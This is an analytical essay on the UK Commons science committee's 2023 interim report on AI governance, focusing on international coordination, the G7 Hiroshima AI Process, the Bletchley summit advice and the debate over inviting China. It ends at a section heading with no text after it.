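# The international coordination challenge in the Commons science committee's 2023 interim report on AI

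## The committee, its inquiry and the international talks on AI in 2023

*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) is an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of eleven British MPs. It lists twelve challenges that any system for governing artificial intelligence (AI) has to meet. The eleventh, the International Coordination challenge, is that countries have to develop the rules for a global technology together. The committee published the report on 31 August 2023, two months before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The report also advises the Government on how to run that summit.

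### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a group of MPs whom the House of Commons appoints to examine the work of a government department. The science committee examines the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and also checks whether policy across government is based on sound scientific evidence. Select committees cannot make law, but they can call witnesses, ask for documents and publish recommendations. The Government must respond to these recommendations but can reject them.

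In the summer of 2023, six of the committee's eleven members, including the chair, Greg Clark, were Conservatives, the party then in government. Four were Labour and one belonged to the Scottish National Party. Eight members, five Conservative and three Labour, met on 19 July to settle the report's text. The minutes record no division, the formal vote held when members disagree. MPs from both main parties therefore supported the advice on international coordination, and most of them were Conservatives.

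The inquiry began on 20 October 2022, weeks before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee set out to study how AI affects society and the economy, whether and how the law should regulate it, and what the Government was proposing. It received over 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses on six days between January and May 2023. The witnesses included computer scientists, executives from Google, Microsoft and BT, teachers, representatives of musicians and actors, and the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence. None represented a foreign government or an intergovernmental body. The committee's evidence on international rules came from academics, companies and trade bodies.

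Clark and his colleagues published early because the speed of AI development had made the debate about regulation more pressing. They had ChatGPT write the opening paragraph of their report, and used it to show that AI was already everywhere but was not yet a perfect substitute for older ways of working. The inquiry continued, and Parliament's record of it, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, dates the final report to 28 May 2024.

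The twelve challenges are bias, privacy, misrepresentation (faked material about real people), access to data, access to computing power, "black box" models whose results cannot be explained, open-source code, intellectual property and copyright, liability for harm, employment, international coordination, and the possibility that AI threatens human life, which the committee called the Existential challenge. On international coordination, the committee said that AI "is a global technology" and that developing frameworks to govern its uses "must be an international undertaking". It also asked the Government to address all twelve challenges both at home and through international engagement, which makes international coordination part of addressing the other eleven.

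### The white paper and the summit

Two government initiatives form the background to the report. The first, the AI white paper of March 2023, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields, with some central support and, at first, no new law. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles when parliamentary time allowed.

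The second was the summit, which the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 7 June 2023 during a visit to Washington for talks with President Biden. According to the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the meeting would consider the risks of AI, including the most advanced "frontier" systems, and how countries could reduce them through "internationally coordinated action". It would bring together "key countries", leading technology companies and researchers to agree safety measures for evaluating and monitoring the most significant risks. The release did not name the countries or the venue, and gave the date only as "this autumn".

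In a second release on 24 August, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, the Government announced that the summit would take place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The committee had agreed the text of its report five weeks earlier, which is why it welcomed a summit "in London" and expected it "in November or December". The committee's press release on publication day, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, gives the correct place and month.

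The timing also meant that the committee wrote without seeing the agenda. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
- a process for continuing international collaboration;
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
- areas for joint research on safety, including ways of evaluating what models can do;
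- examples of how safe AI could do good around the world.

### The forums already discussing AI

Governments were already discussing AI in several international forums. In its August release, the British government promised that the summit would build on work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the United Nations and the bodies that write technical standards, as well as on the "recently agreed G7 Hiroshima AI Process".

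These forums differ in membership and in what they can produce. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, does research and issues non-binding recommendations, including its 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the G7 has since built on. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts now supported by the OECD's secretariat, runs practical projects. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was drafting a treaty on AI that would bind the countries that joined it.

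The UN has by far the widest membership, but its work on AI was at an early stage. Sunak's June announcement included a plan for the British Foreign Secretary to convene the Security Council's first briefing on AI that July. By the end of October, the Secretary-General had also created an AI advisory board, as the technology news site VentureBeat noted in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*.

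### The G7 Hiroshima AI Process

The G7's talks dealt more directly than the others with the new generation of AI models. The group consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also takes part. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and to hold its discussions by the end of the year with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quoted the leaders' list of possible subjects: governance, intellectual property, transparency, information manipulation by foreign actors, and responsible use. At least three of these overlap with the committee's challenges. *G7 nations create working group to establish common AI standards*, a report by the Institution of Engineering and Technology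 (IET), quotes the leaders as also wanting rules "in line with our shared democratic values".

OECD staff spent the summer compiling a study of the risks and opportunities. The G7 digital ministers endorsed it on 7 September 2023 and set out ten draft principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the draft, developers would take safety measures before releasing a model and look for its weaknesses afterwards. They would report publicly on what it can and cannot do, protect it against cyberattacks and insiders, and develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated content. The ministers also called for cooperation with "like-minded partners", including emerging and developing economies. The committee had used almost the same phrase a week earlier, but it is common in diplomacy, so the similarity means little.

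On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, and called on developers to commit to the code. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions as "voluntary guidance". In the guiding principles, the G7 members left each jurisdiction free to apply the principles in its own way, and asked organisations to follow them while governments worked on more lasting or more detailed rules. This made agreement easier, because the EU, which was finishing a binding AI Act, and Britain, which was planning no immediate legislation, could both accept the same text without changing course. It also meant that a company could ignore the code without penalty.

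In December 2023 the ministers combined the OECD study, the principles, the code and a programme of joint projects into what they called a Comprehensive Policy Framework. This did not settle how to check whether companies were following the code, and during Italy's G7 presidency in 2024 the members asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring it. The resulting *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened on 7 February 2025. It is a questionnaire based on the eleven actions, in which organisations describe how they assess risks, report incidents and share information. The OECD publishes their answers.

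Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to pledge to submit a report. The OECD stresses that taking part does not amount to endorsement or certification, as CADE noted at the launch in *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The reports make it easier to compare what companies say about their own practices, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies do.

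Take-up was modest at first. The initial round produced 25 reports, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, counted 25 organisations with published reports on 4 May 2026 on its page *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version, which has separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use them, and covers newer technology such as AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, alongside many small firms, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Google and Anthropic are not on the launch list, although Anthropic had stated in March 2026 that it was using the framework to report on its safety policy. The list is broad because the OECD wanted smaller organisations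 to join, so the number of pledges is a poor guide to how closely the code binds the few frontier companies for which the G7 wrote it.

More governments now support the Hiroshima AI Process too. Its Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries, dates from May 2024 and had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, with 38 companies and other organisations as partners (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). That month, 34 members took part in its meeting in Tokyo, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). They announced a voluntary action plan of workshops, training courses and studies of how different countries' frameworks fit together.

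The G7 still backs the Hiroshima process. Its digital ministers commended the revised questionnaire on 29 May 2026, and the G7 declaration calls it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to AI risk closer together. At the leaders' summit in Evian the following month, however, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session on access to frontier models and threats to national security, as Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and the company had shut them down worldwide. Bitter, who writes for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, does not mention the Hiroshima process. One article is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the rest of the record, in which the process has become a standing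 arrangement for voluntary reporting while leaders discuss the harder questions of access and security separately.

### The interim report's silence

The interim report does not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI or the Council of Europe. The committee's only comment on where governments might coordinate was that there are "various international fora where such discussions could take place" (paragraph 80).

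The committee did not explain the omission. It probably knew about the process, because it cited the Government's press release of 7 June, in which ministers referred to the G7's discussions at Hiroshima and promised to build on work at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership. It may have left the process out because the talks were only two months old when it agreed its text and had not yet produced any principles or code. But the report covered other unfinished work, including the draft EU AI Act and a legislative plan that the US Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had only outlined.

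Someone who read only the report would therefore not learn that a group of democracies, including Britain, had already begun to negotiate common guidance for AI developers. According to *AI Governance Update*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, the Government named the process in its reply to the committee of 16 November 2023 and promised to stay involved.

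## Why the committee said AI rules had to be international

The committee wanted an international approach to AI for two reasons. It thought countries faced the same problems and should deal with them together. It also feared that if Britain did not help write the rules, it would end up following rules written by others. The committee did not separate these arguments, although they rest on different evidence and can lead to different policies.

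### Three approaches to regulation

The committee began with the differences between Britain, the European Union and the United States. Britain was relying on existing regulators and the white paper's principles. The EU was negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and which sorts AI systems by risk. The draft banned some uses, including predictive policing and emotion recognition. It set stricter duties for high-risk systems and required generative tools such as ChatGPT to meet transparency rules. Press reports suggested that the law might not apply in full until 2026.

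The United States relied on voluntary action. In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding set of five principles. Two of these were that people should know when they are dealing with an automated system and that they should be able to reach a human instead. In May 2023, after meeting the leaders of Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI, the White House called on developers to act responsibly. Chuck Schumer then promised to begin work on legislation in the autumn.

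Industry witnesses preferred the British approach, and all the critics of the EU's approach whom the committee quoted spoke for business. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK called the EU "a model of how not to do it". Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK objected to the fixed list of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, which she expected to become outdated quickly. The committee also cited an open letter in which executives from 150 businesses warned of disproportionate costs. It did not quote Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, who answered the same question as Milward and thought "some elements of the EU are worth looking at". His reply is in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 22 February, published under the committee's earlier name.

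### Similar problems and common principles

The committee argued for international cooperation in only a few sentences. It reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology in use everywhere, so its global effects "demand a coordinated response" (paragraph 79). It cited one witness in support, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford.

Osborne's own words were more cautious. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) for 25 January, the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked him whether regulation could be universal or could differ between countries. Osborne thought some overriding principles were possible and that "in an ideal world, those would be harmonised among different nations", because countries faced very similar problems, such as bias, privacy, military uses, the effects of social media and the disruption of jobs. He had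 earlier told Greg Clark that governance had to consider each application of AI on its merits.

The interim report turned this into a statement that "internationally agreed and harmonised principles" were desirable. Countries can harmonise their principles by copying one another, but they have to negotiate to reach an international agreement. Neither version calls for countries to share a single law.

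Facing similar problems is also a weak reason for countries to make joint rules. Every country has road accidents, but each can set its own speed limits. Countries need to act together when one country's choices affect people in another, or when a national regulator cannot reach whoever is responsible. The committee had some evidence of this but did not use it in its case for coordination. Its discussion of liability described how international AI supply chains, made up of cloud services, data centres and outside sources of data, make it hard to decide who should answer for harm.

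Milward suggested to the committee that Britain could manage with less coordination by regulating the uses of AI, since a system would then have to meet British standards wherever it was built. The white paper also focused on uses. This approach can work for a bank or an employer in Britain, but it offers little protection against someone abroad who uses AI to fake a British politician's voice or design a weapon. The need for international rules therefore varies among the twelve challenges. The committee wrote that "many" of them were "international in nature" (paragraph 109), but did not say which.

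The committee did not say how much countries had to agree on. In paragraph 123 it accepted that governments "may choose different ways" to address the challenges, so its "international undertaking" did not mean identical laws. It listed the white paper's proposal for a government team to promote "interoperability" with other countries' frameworks, but did not develop it. In practice, interoperability could mean that a company which had passed a safety test in one country would not have to repeat it in another.

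### The link to the existential challenge

The committee had a better reason for joint rules in its twelfth challenge, which concerns dangers that no country can keep out alone. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, warned in writing of new biological or chemical weapons, unintended military escalation and weaker nuclear deterrence. The committee also cited people who feared that AI more capable than humans could destroy humanity.

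Aaron Bell, a Conservative member, asked Michael Cohen, a doctoral student who worked with Osborne, whether regulation could remove that last danger. Bell pointed out that this would take global rules, which nobody would have to obey. Cohen asked the MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone. If every government understood what the button did, none would race to reach it. A country that broke the global rules would gain nothing, whereas in an ordinary arms race a country can gain by building weapons while its rivals hold back.

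Cohen's argument works only if governments think catastrophe is likely enough. If a government considers catastrophe ten times as bad as dominance would be good, it will still want to pursue dominance when it puts the chance of catastrophe below about 9%. A government that puts the chance at 5% will therefore go ahead, even if others put it at 20% and hold back. Cohen made a shared understanding of the risks a condition of his argument. The British Government did not meet that condition, since its white paper described existential risks as "high impact but low probability".

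Osborne found "some reason for hope" in the control of nuclear weapons, which had worked fairly well for several decades even though they also offered a strategic advantage. If governments came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, he said, "perhaps we could arrive at similar frameworks for governing it". The committee reported that he thought the nuclear framework "offered a template", which is more confident than what he said. It left out the warning he gave moments later that the United States and China were already in an AI arms race, as were the technology companies.

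Citing an article in Vox, the committee reported the main objection, which was that governments would find it very hard to reach a shared understanding of AI and to set up inspections like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is harder for inspectors to tell from outside a data centre what its computers are doing than to count missiles. Cohen's proposal would narrow the task by restricting only systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world and leaving most other AI alone, but inspectors would still have to tell the two apart.

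The committee's strongest reason for international rules was the possible threat AI poses to human life, which was also the risk its sources disputed most. Some experts thought the subject was a distraction. The committee quoted Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, who complained that a focus on human-level AI left no room for rational discussion of other outcomes. The committee did not take sides, writing that "some people think" AI is a major threat to human life and that governance should protect national security if they might be right.

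### The fear of following other countries' rules

The committee's argument about influence begins with a forecast it had heard, that the EU and the United States were likely to become the "de facto global standard-setters in AI governance" (paragraph 80). A de facto standard is a rule that companies follow even outside the place that made it, because they find it easier to meet one rule everywhere. The committee cited only one source for the forecast, a written submission on behalf of an association of specialists in technology law, *BILETA Response to UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Governance of AI* (Romero Moreno, Harbinja and colleagues, 2022). The submission was written before the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act and before Schumer announced his plan.

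An invented example shows how such a standard could spread. A firm sells software for sorting job applications in both Britain and the EU. EU law requires detailed records and human checks, and British law does not. The firm has to build the stricter version if it wants European customers. A second, lighter version for Britain would save £100,000 a year in record-keeping but cost £500,000 a year to maintain, so the firm sells the EU version in both places. British employers then get software designed to rules that Parliament never voted on. The result would change if the British version cost less to maintain than it saved, or if the EU's rules were so costly that the firm gave up its European customers.

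Data protection offers a precedent. According to Mok (2025), *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, many multinational firms extended their compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to other parts of the world, and many governments copied the law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". It depends on the size of the European market and needs no treaty. Companies can also have their own reasons to want a single standard. At a later parliamentary inquiry, technology firms told MPs and peers that they would welcome more harmonised rules worldwide, as Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports.

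The committee feared that the same thing would happen with AI while Britain waited to legislate. The parliamentary session due to open in November 2023 would be the last before a general election, and a law left until after the election was unlikely before late 2025. By then the EU AI Act "could become the de facto standard and be hard to displace" (paragraph 106). Other countries' frameworks might prevail "even if they are less effective than what the UK can offer" (paragraph 124). The committee therefore called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the new session. It specified only one provision for the bill, the "due regard" duty on regulators that ministers were already considering.

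A bill like that would have done little about the problem the committee described. A duty on British regulators sets no design requirements for software firms, so the firm in the example would still follow the EU's rules. To compete with the AI Act, Britain would have needed requirements that companies could adopt in other markets, or an agreement with the EU to recognise each other's checks. A bill could still have shown that Britain was serious and given its ministers more authority in negotiations. The committee may have meant this when it said a bill would help Rishi Sunak's ambition to make Britain a leader in AI governance.

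The committee later softened its position. In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* endorsed the existing approach of regulating sector by sector. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the committee now wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate.

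### Cooperation and competition

The committee did not consider copying the EU's AI Act, which would have given Britain and the EU common rules, because it also wanted Britain to lead. In its press release, the committee called the Bletchley summit a "golden opportunity" for Britain to lead world thinking on AI governance. A country that wants to lead has a reason to keep its own approach distinct, which makes agreement harder. Some MPs saw an advantage in being different. The member who opened another UK Parliament evidence session suggested that divergence from the EU, "if managed properly", could make Britain more competitive.

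Much of the evidence under the committee's heading "International coordination" was about competition. The committee quoted Joseph's warning that Britain could be "left behind" by large technology companies and possibly China. In the transcript, he was asking for national investment in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and was not discussing rules. Milward's remark that "the West" had to stay ahead came in answer to a question about Chinese repression. It is an argument for democracies to develop AI faster than their rivals and has little bearing on rules that all countries could accept.

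The same session contained better evidence for cooperation. Joseph said Britain would need "even more international collaboration". Jen Gennai of Google recommended setting global expectations through the OECD, the G7 and the technical standards bodies ISO and IEEE. The committee quoted neither of them on this, and its report left out the forums Gennai had named.

Haydn Belfield and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge, came closest to combining the two arguments in their submission. They thought Britain could steer the global discussion towards rules compatible with its own, while acting "as a bridge between different systems" (paragraph 118). That would require the EU and the United States to want Britain in that role, and the committee had no oral evidence from either government. Some written evidence came from abroad, including a submission co-written by a political adviser in the German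 Parliament, but the committee did not cite it in these passages.

### The forecast in late 2026

The forecast has held up better for the EU than for the United States. The AI Act took effect in August 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

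These powers give American companies a strong reason to follow the Act in Europe. To set a global standard, the Act would also have to change what they do elsewhere, and Mok considers the Brussels effect weaker for AI than it was for data protection. Many governments now want their own models and control over their own data, while the United States and China use subsidies and export controls to compete. Within Europe, critics in France and Germany call the Act too burdensome for small firms. Mok's essay is a policy argument that does not measure how companies behave, but Mok names no company that follows the Act worldwide.

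The United States has not produced a legal standard for others to follow. President Biden's order of October 2023 introduced requirements to report safety tests, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump's plan of July 2025 aims to export American AI to allies and criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome rules. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely after that month's midterm elections, although Trump would still have to sign it.

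The forecast also left out China. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan for global AI governance that would give the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, a leading role in setting standards. Mok sees this as part of a long-standing Chinese effort to move rule-making towards bodies that governments control.

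## The advice for the summit and the question of China

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee set out its advice for the Bletchley summit in two paragraphs of the interim report, 119 and 120. They contain three recommendations:

1. The twelve challenges should form the basis of the international discussions.
2. The Government should invite "as wide a range of countries as possible", because the summit should aim at a shared international understanding of AI's challenges and opportunities.
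3. Like-minded countries, meaning those that share liberal, democratic values, should have a forum of their own. There they could develop "enhanced mutual protection" against actors, "state and otherwise", who are enemies of those values.

The committee based the third recommendation on AI's importance to national security. It wanted Britain to discuss the problems of AI with almost everyone and to plan its defences with countries it trusted.

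### What the committee left open

The first recommendation implied a long agenda. In June the Government had promised a meeting about the most significant risks, but the twelve challenges also include copyright, jobs and bias. The committee did not rank the challenges or say which belonged at the summit and which in the forum. The Existential challenge seems to belong in both, because governments need a wide meeting to reach a common view of the danger but would probably want to discuss their own defences in private.

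The committee gave even less detail about the forum. It did not say which countries would belong, who would set it up, whether it would meet at Bletchley or become permanent, or what its members would owe one another. "Mutual protection" could mean exchanging warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks or promising to come to each other's aid. The report's summary describes the enemies as those who "would use AI to achieve their ends", a limit missing from paragraph 120.

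The committee also did not explain how the forum would relate to existing alliances. Bloomberg's *UK MPs Propose Allies Form AI Union to Guard Against Adversaries* (2023) noted that Britain already belongs to NATO and shares intelligence with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes group. Greg Clark seems to have had a different membership in mind. He gave the United States and Japan as examples of like-minded countries. Both are in the G7, but Japan is not in NATO or Five Eyes.

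### Sunak's answer in July

The advice on invitations went further than the Prime Minister's plan. On 4 July 2023 Rishi Sunak gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees. Clark asked him whether the summit was for like-minded countries or all countries, "a bit like the International Atomic Energy Agency". That agency, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, includes China and Russia.

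According to the Liaison Committee's transcript, Sunak replied that his thinking was at an early stage and that he wanted to bring "some of those countries" together. Clark responded, "So all countries together," and Sunak corrected him, saying the summit was for people "who are thinking about these things in a similar way". He said an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency was a long way off and that talking with like-minded countries was a sensible first step.

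Clark had mentioned the atomic agency only as an example of a body open to all countries, but the committee wrote in its interim report that he had asked whether Sunak meant to use the summit to establish a comparable organisation. The committee also left out Sunak's correction. Its readers would conclude that the Prime Minister was cautious about creating a new institution, but would not learn that he was also leaning towards a smaller guest list.

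The committee agreed with Sunak that AI "does not respect national borders". He wanted to start with like-minded countries, but the committee wanted a wide range of countries at the summit from the start, and a separate forum for like-minded countries to discuss security. It did not ask for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### China in the committee's advice

The committee never wrote that the Government should invite China. It mentioned the country three times, in paragraphs 116 and 117. Two mentions come from the evidence of Adrian Joseph and Hugh Milward, who spoke of China as a competitor, and the third is in the description of the atomic agency's membership.

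The advice therefore covered China only by inference, though the inference is strong. "As wide a range of countries as possible" would ordinarily include one of the leading AI powers, and a shared understanding of AI's dangers would be worth much less without China. However, the words "as possible" meant that ministers could have decided that inviting China was not possible.

One can also infer that China could not join the forum, because a one-party state does not meet the test of liberal, democratic values. But this would not automatically make China one of the "enemies" in paragraph 120. The committee named no hostile state, and a country could be outside the forum without being a threat to its members.

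Clark had already outlined both parts of the advice in a Commons debate on 29 June (House of Commons, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He wanted a consensus "at least among like-minded countries, and preferably beyond". David Davis, a Conservative former minister, objected that this would be futile without China. Clark answered that it should be "a global initiative", with like-minded nations working together on security.

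Clark cited human cloning as evidence that countries could agree on limits, because he believed every country, including China, regarded cloning as wrong. The comparison is weak because a government gives up very little by banning cloning but could lose economic and military power by holding back on AI.

When the report came out, Clark told a press conference that Sunak should invite China "to have as many voices there as possible", according to Bloomberg. He did not expect the summit to resolve some of the security questions, for which "we'd need a more trusted forum". His remarks confirm how he, as chair, understood the advice, but the committee had not agreed those words. Trust is also a slightly different test from democracy, since Britain can distrust a democracy or trust a government that is not democratic.

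Members of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee may have found it easier to agree on a text that did not name China. At the committee's hearing in February, Graham Stringer spoke of "genocidal regimes such as China" and asked about the repression of the Uyghurs. He attended the July meeting at which the committee approved the report. The minutes do not show whether the members discussed naming China.

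People following the launch could have heard only half of the advice, depending on the source. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release quoted the passage on wide invitations and mentioned neither China nor the forum. Bloomberg's headline was about the forum.

### The dispute over the invitation

Conservative MPs had been arguing for China's inclusion since June. Devlin (2023) reported on 8 June, in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, that the Prime Minister's office had said only that "like-minded" countries would be invited. Tobias Ellwood, chair of the defence committee, said China should "absolutely" be there. He compared AI to nuclear power and wanted strict international rules with "total buy-in from the start". Alicia Kearns, chair of the foreign affairs committee, wanted to learn more about China's capabilities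 and to seek global standards.

In August Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the business and trade committee, also wrote that China "ought to be" at the summit. He accepted that tension between China and the United States would keep military AI off the agenda, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023). By then, ministers and officials were debating whether China should attend.

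Inviting China became politically harder in September. James Cleverly had just made the first visit to China by a British Foreign Secretary in five years when news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied it. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing had sanctioned, told Channel 4 News on 11 September that he did not believe China should be at the summit. HuffPost UK reported that he also told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it "only makes us look weak".

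Stacey and Milmo (2023) reported on 16 September, in *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns*, that Downing Street had already invited China but Sunak was considering letting Chinese officials attend only one of the two days. Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, arguing that Britain could not keep the public safe from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading ...".

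When reporters asked whether China now counted as "like-minded", Sunak's spokesman avoided the question, calling China "an authoritarian country" with which Britain should engage only when this served the public (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). In practice, the Government had abandoned its original test for invitations within three weeks of the committee's report. There is no evidence that the report was the reason, and the internal debate had begun earlier.

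Other ministers defended the decision over the following weeks. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, told the Financial Times that there could be no "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China". He argued that obvious differences with less liberal countries did not make engagement pointless.

One MP asked the science department what assessment it had made of the invitation's effect on national security. The minister Paul Scully replied on 17 October in a written answer, *China* (2023). He repeated Cleverly's argument and concluded that the invitation was in the national interest, but did not describe any assessment.

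A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as Prime Minister, sent him a letter asking him to reconsider. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and reminded him that in 2020 Dowden himself had decided to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. She also objected that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed". City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter at length.

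On 26 October Dowden said that China had accepted the invitation, although he would "wait and see" who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). Sunak defended inviting China the same day, saying in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

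Some of Beijing's critics agreed with him. The Conservative MP Bob Seely, who wanted a tougher policy on China, called the invitation "broadly good news". He worried that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but thought it was too early to exclude it. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported his comments and the plan to hold the summit's second day without Chinese officials.

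### Chatham House's assessment

Two days before the summit, the think tank Chatham House supported inviting China, with reservations. Its *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) acknowledged that the invitation seemed to contradict British policy. The Government's strategy had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge, and Britain and its allies had blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's email software. But the strategy had also left room for constructive relations where these served the global public good.

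Chatham House gave two main reasons for inviting China. It was a leader in AI, and it had already written detailed regulations for emerging technology, which would affect other countries too. China's use of AI also illustrated some of the risks the summit was meant to address.

China's attendance was still uncertain. The United States had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. A day later President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House thought China might be keeping the option to withdraw late.

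It recommended a "delicate approach" that would persuade doubters at home and among allies while remaining cautious about the risks, but did not say what precautions ministers should take. Part of its case had little to do with safety. It argued that, because several G7 leaders were expected to stay away, China's presence would make the summit more important and help Britain's claim to leadership.

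### How strong the arguments were

The ministers were right that a safety plan which leaves out a leading developer has a large gap. But an invitation would not fill that gap by itself, because China could attend and change nothing. Britain could reasonably expect only a better idea of how Chinese officials saw the risks, and contacts to use in a crisis. The invitation did not need to achieve much to be worthwhile, because excluding China would have done nothing to slow its AI development, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* argued after the summit. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the decision to invite China "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

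Truss's warning about broken promises would have carried more weight against a treaty setting limits that somebody had to check. Sunak's stated aims were an international statement on the risks and a panel of experts to report on the science, and China would have had little to gain by cheating on either. Michael Cohen's argument about the button on Mars also did not depend on trust.

Her objection to repression points to a problem with the committee's advice, which asked for both a broad agenda and a broad guest list without discussing how the two conflict. A state that uses surveillance to control its citizens is unlikely to agree with democracies about privacy or bias, except in very general terms. So the more of the twelve challenges the summit took up, the harder it would be to reach an agreement that included China. The Government's narrower focus on frontier AI made it easier to include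 China, but left less room for the other challenges.

### Whether two tiers answer the objections

Separating the summit from a trusted forum best addresses Seely's worry, because Britain and its allies can keep intelligence, details of their defences and the results of sensitive tests out of the wider meeting. The separation does much less to address the objections of Duncan Smith, who opposed engagement itself, or Truss, who did not want China to take part.

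The subjects are also hard to separate. Suppose British researchers find that an AI model can help someone with little training to make a dangerous virus. To persuade China to take the danger seriously, they have to show its officials some evidence, but the most convincing evidence may also explain how to make the virus or reveal what British intelligence knows. If they share it only with allies, China has to accept the finding without seeing the evidence. Scully had listed misuse leading to biological attacks and cyberattacks among the summit's subjects, so this problem would have come up in the open discussions.

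Excluding China from part of the talks also risked offending it. Cui Hongjian, a Chinese professor, told the Global Times that China could refuse to come if Britain restricted it to one day. China Daily (2023) called it "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to wait for decisions by "like-minded" countries, and said the summit risked becoming a tool of Washington. Both are Communist Party newspapers and had an interest in pressing for full participation. China accepted the invitation even though the British press had reported the possible restriction weeks earlier, so the threat of a boycott was probably overstated.

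The forum could also complicate relations with countries that are neither close allies nor rivals. Seely expected open and closed societies to compete for influence over AI in India, the Middle East and South America. Some governments there would fail a strict test of liberal, democratic values, but Britain might still want their help against AI-assisted crime or terrorism. The committee did not say whether such governments could take part in any of the forum's work.

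## What the summit and later governments did with the advice

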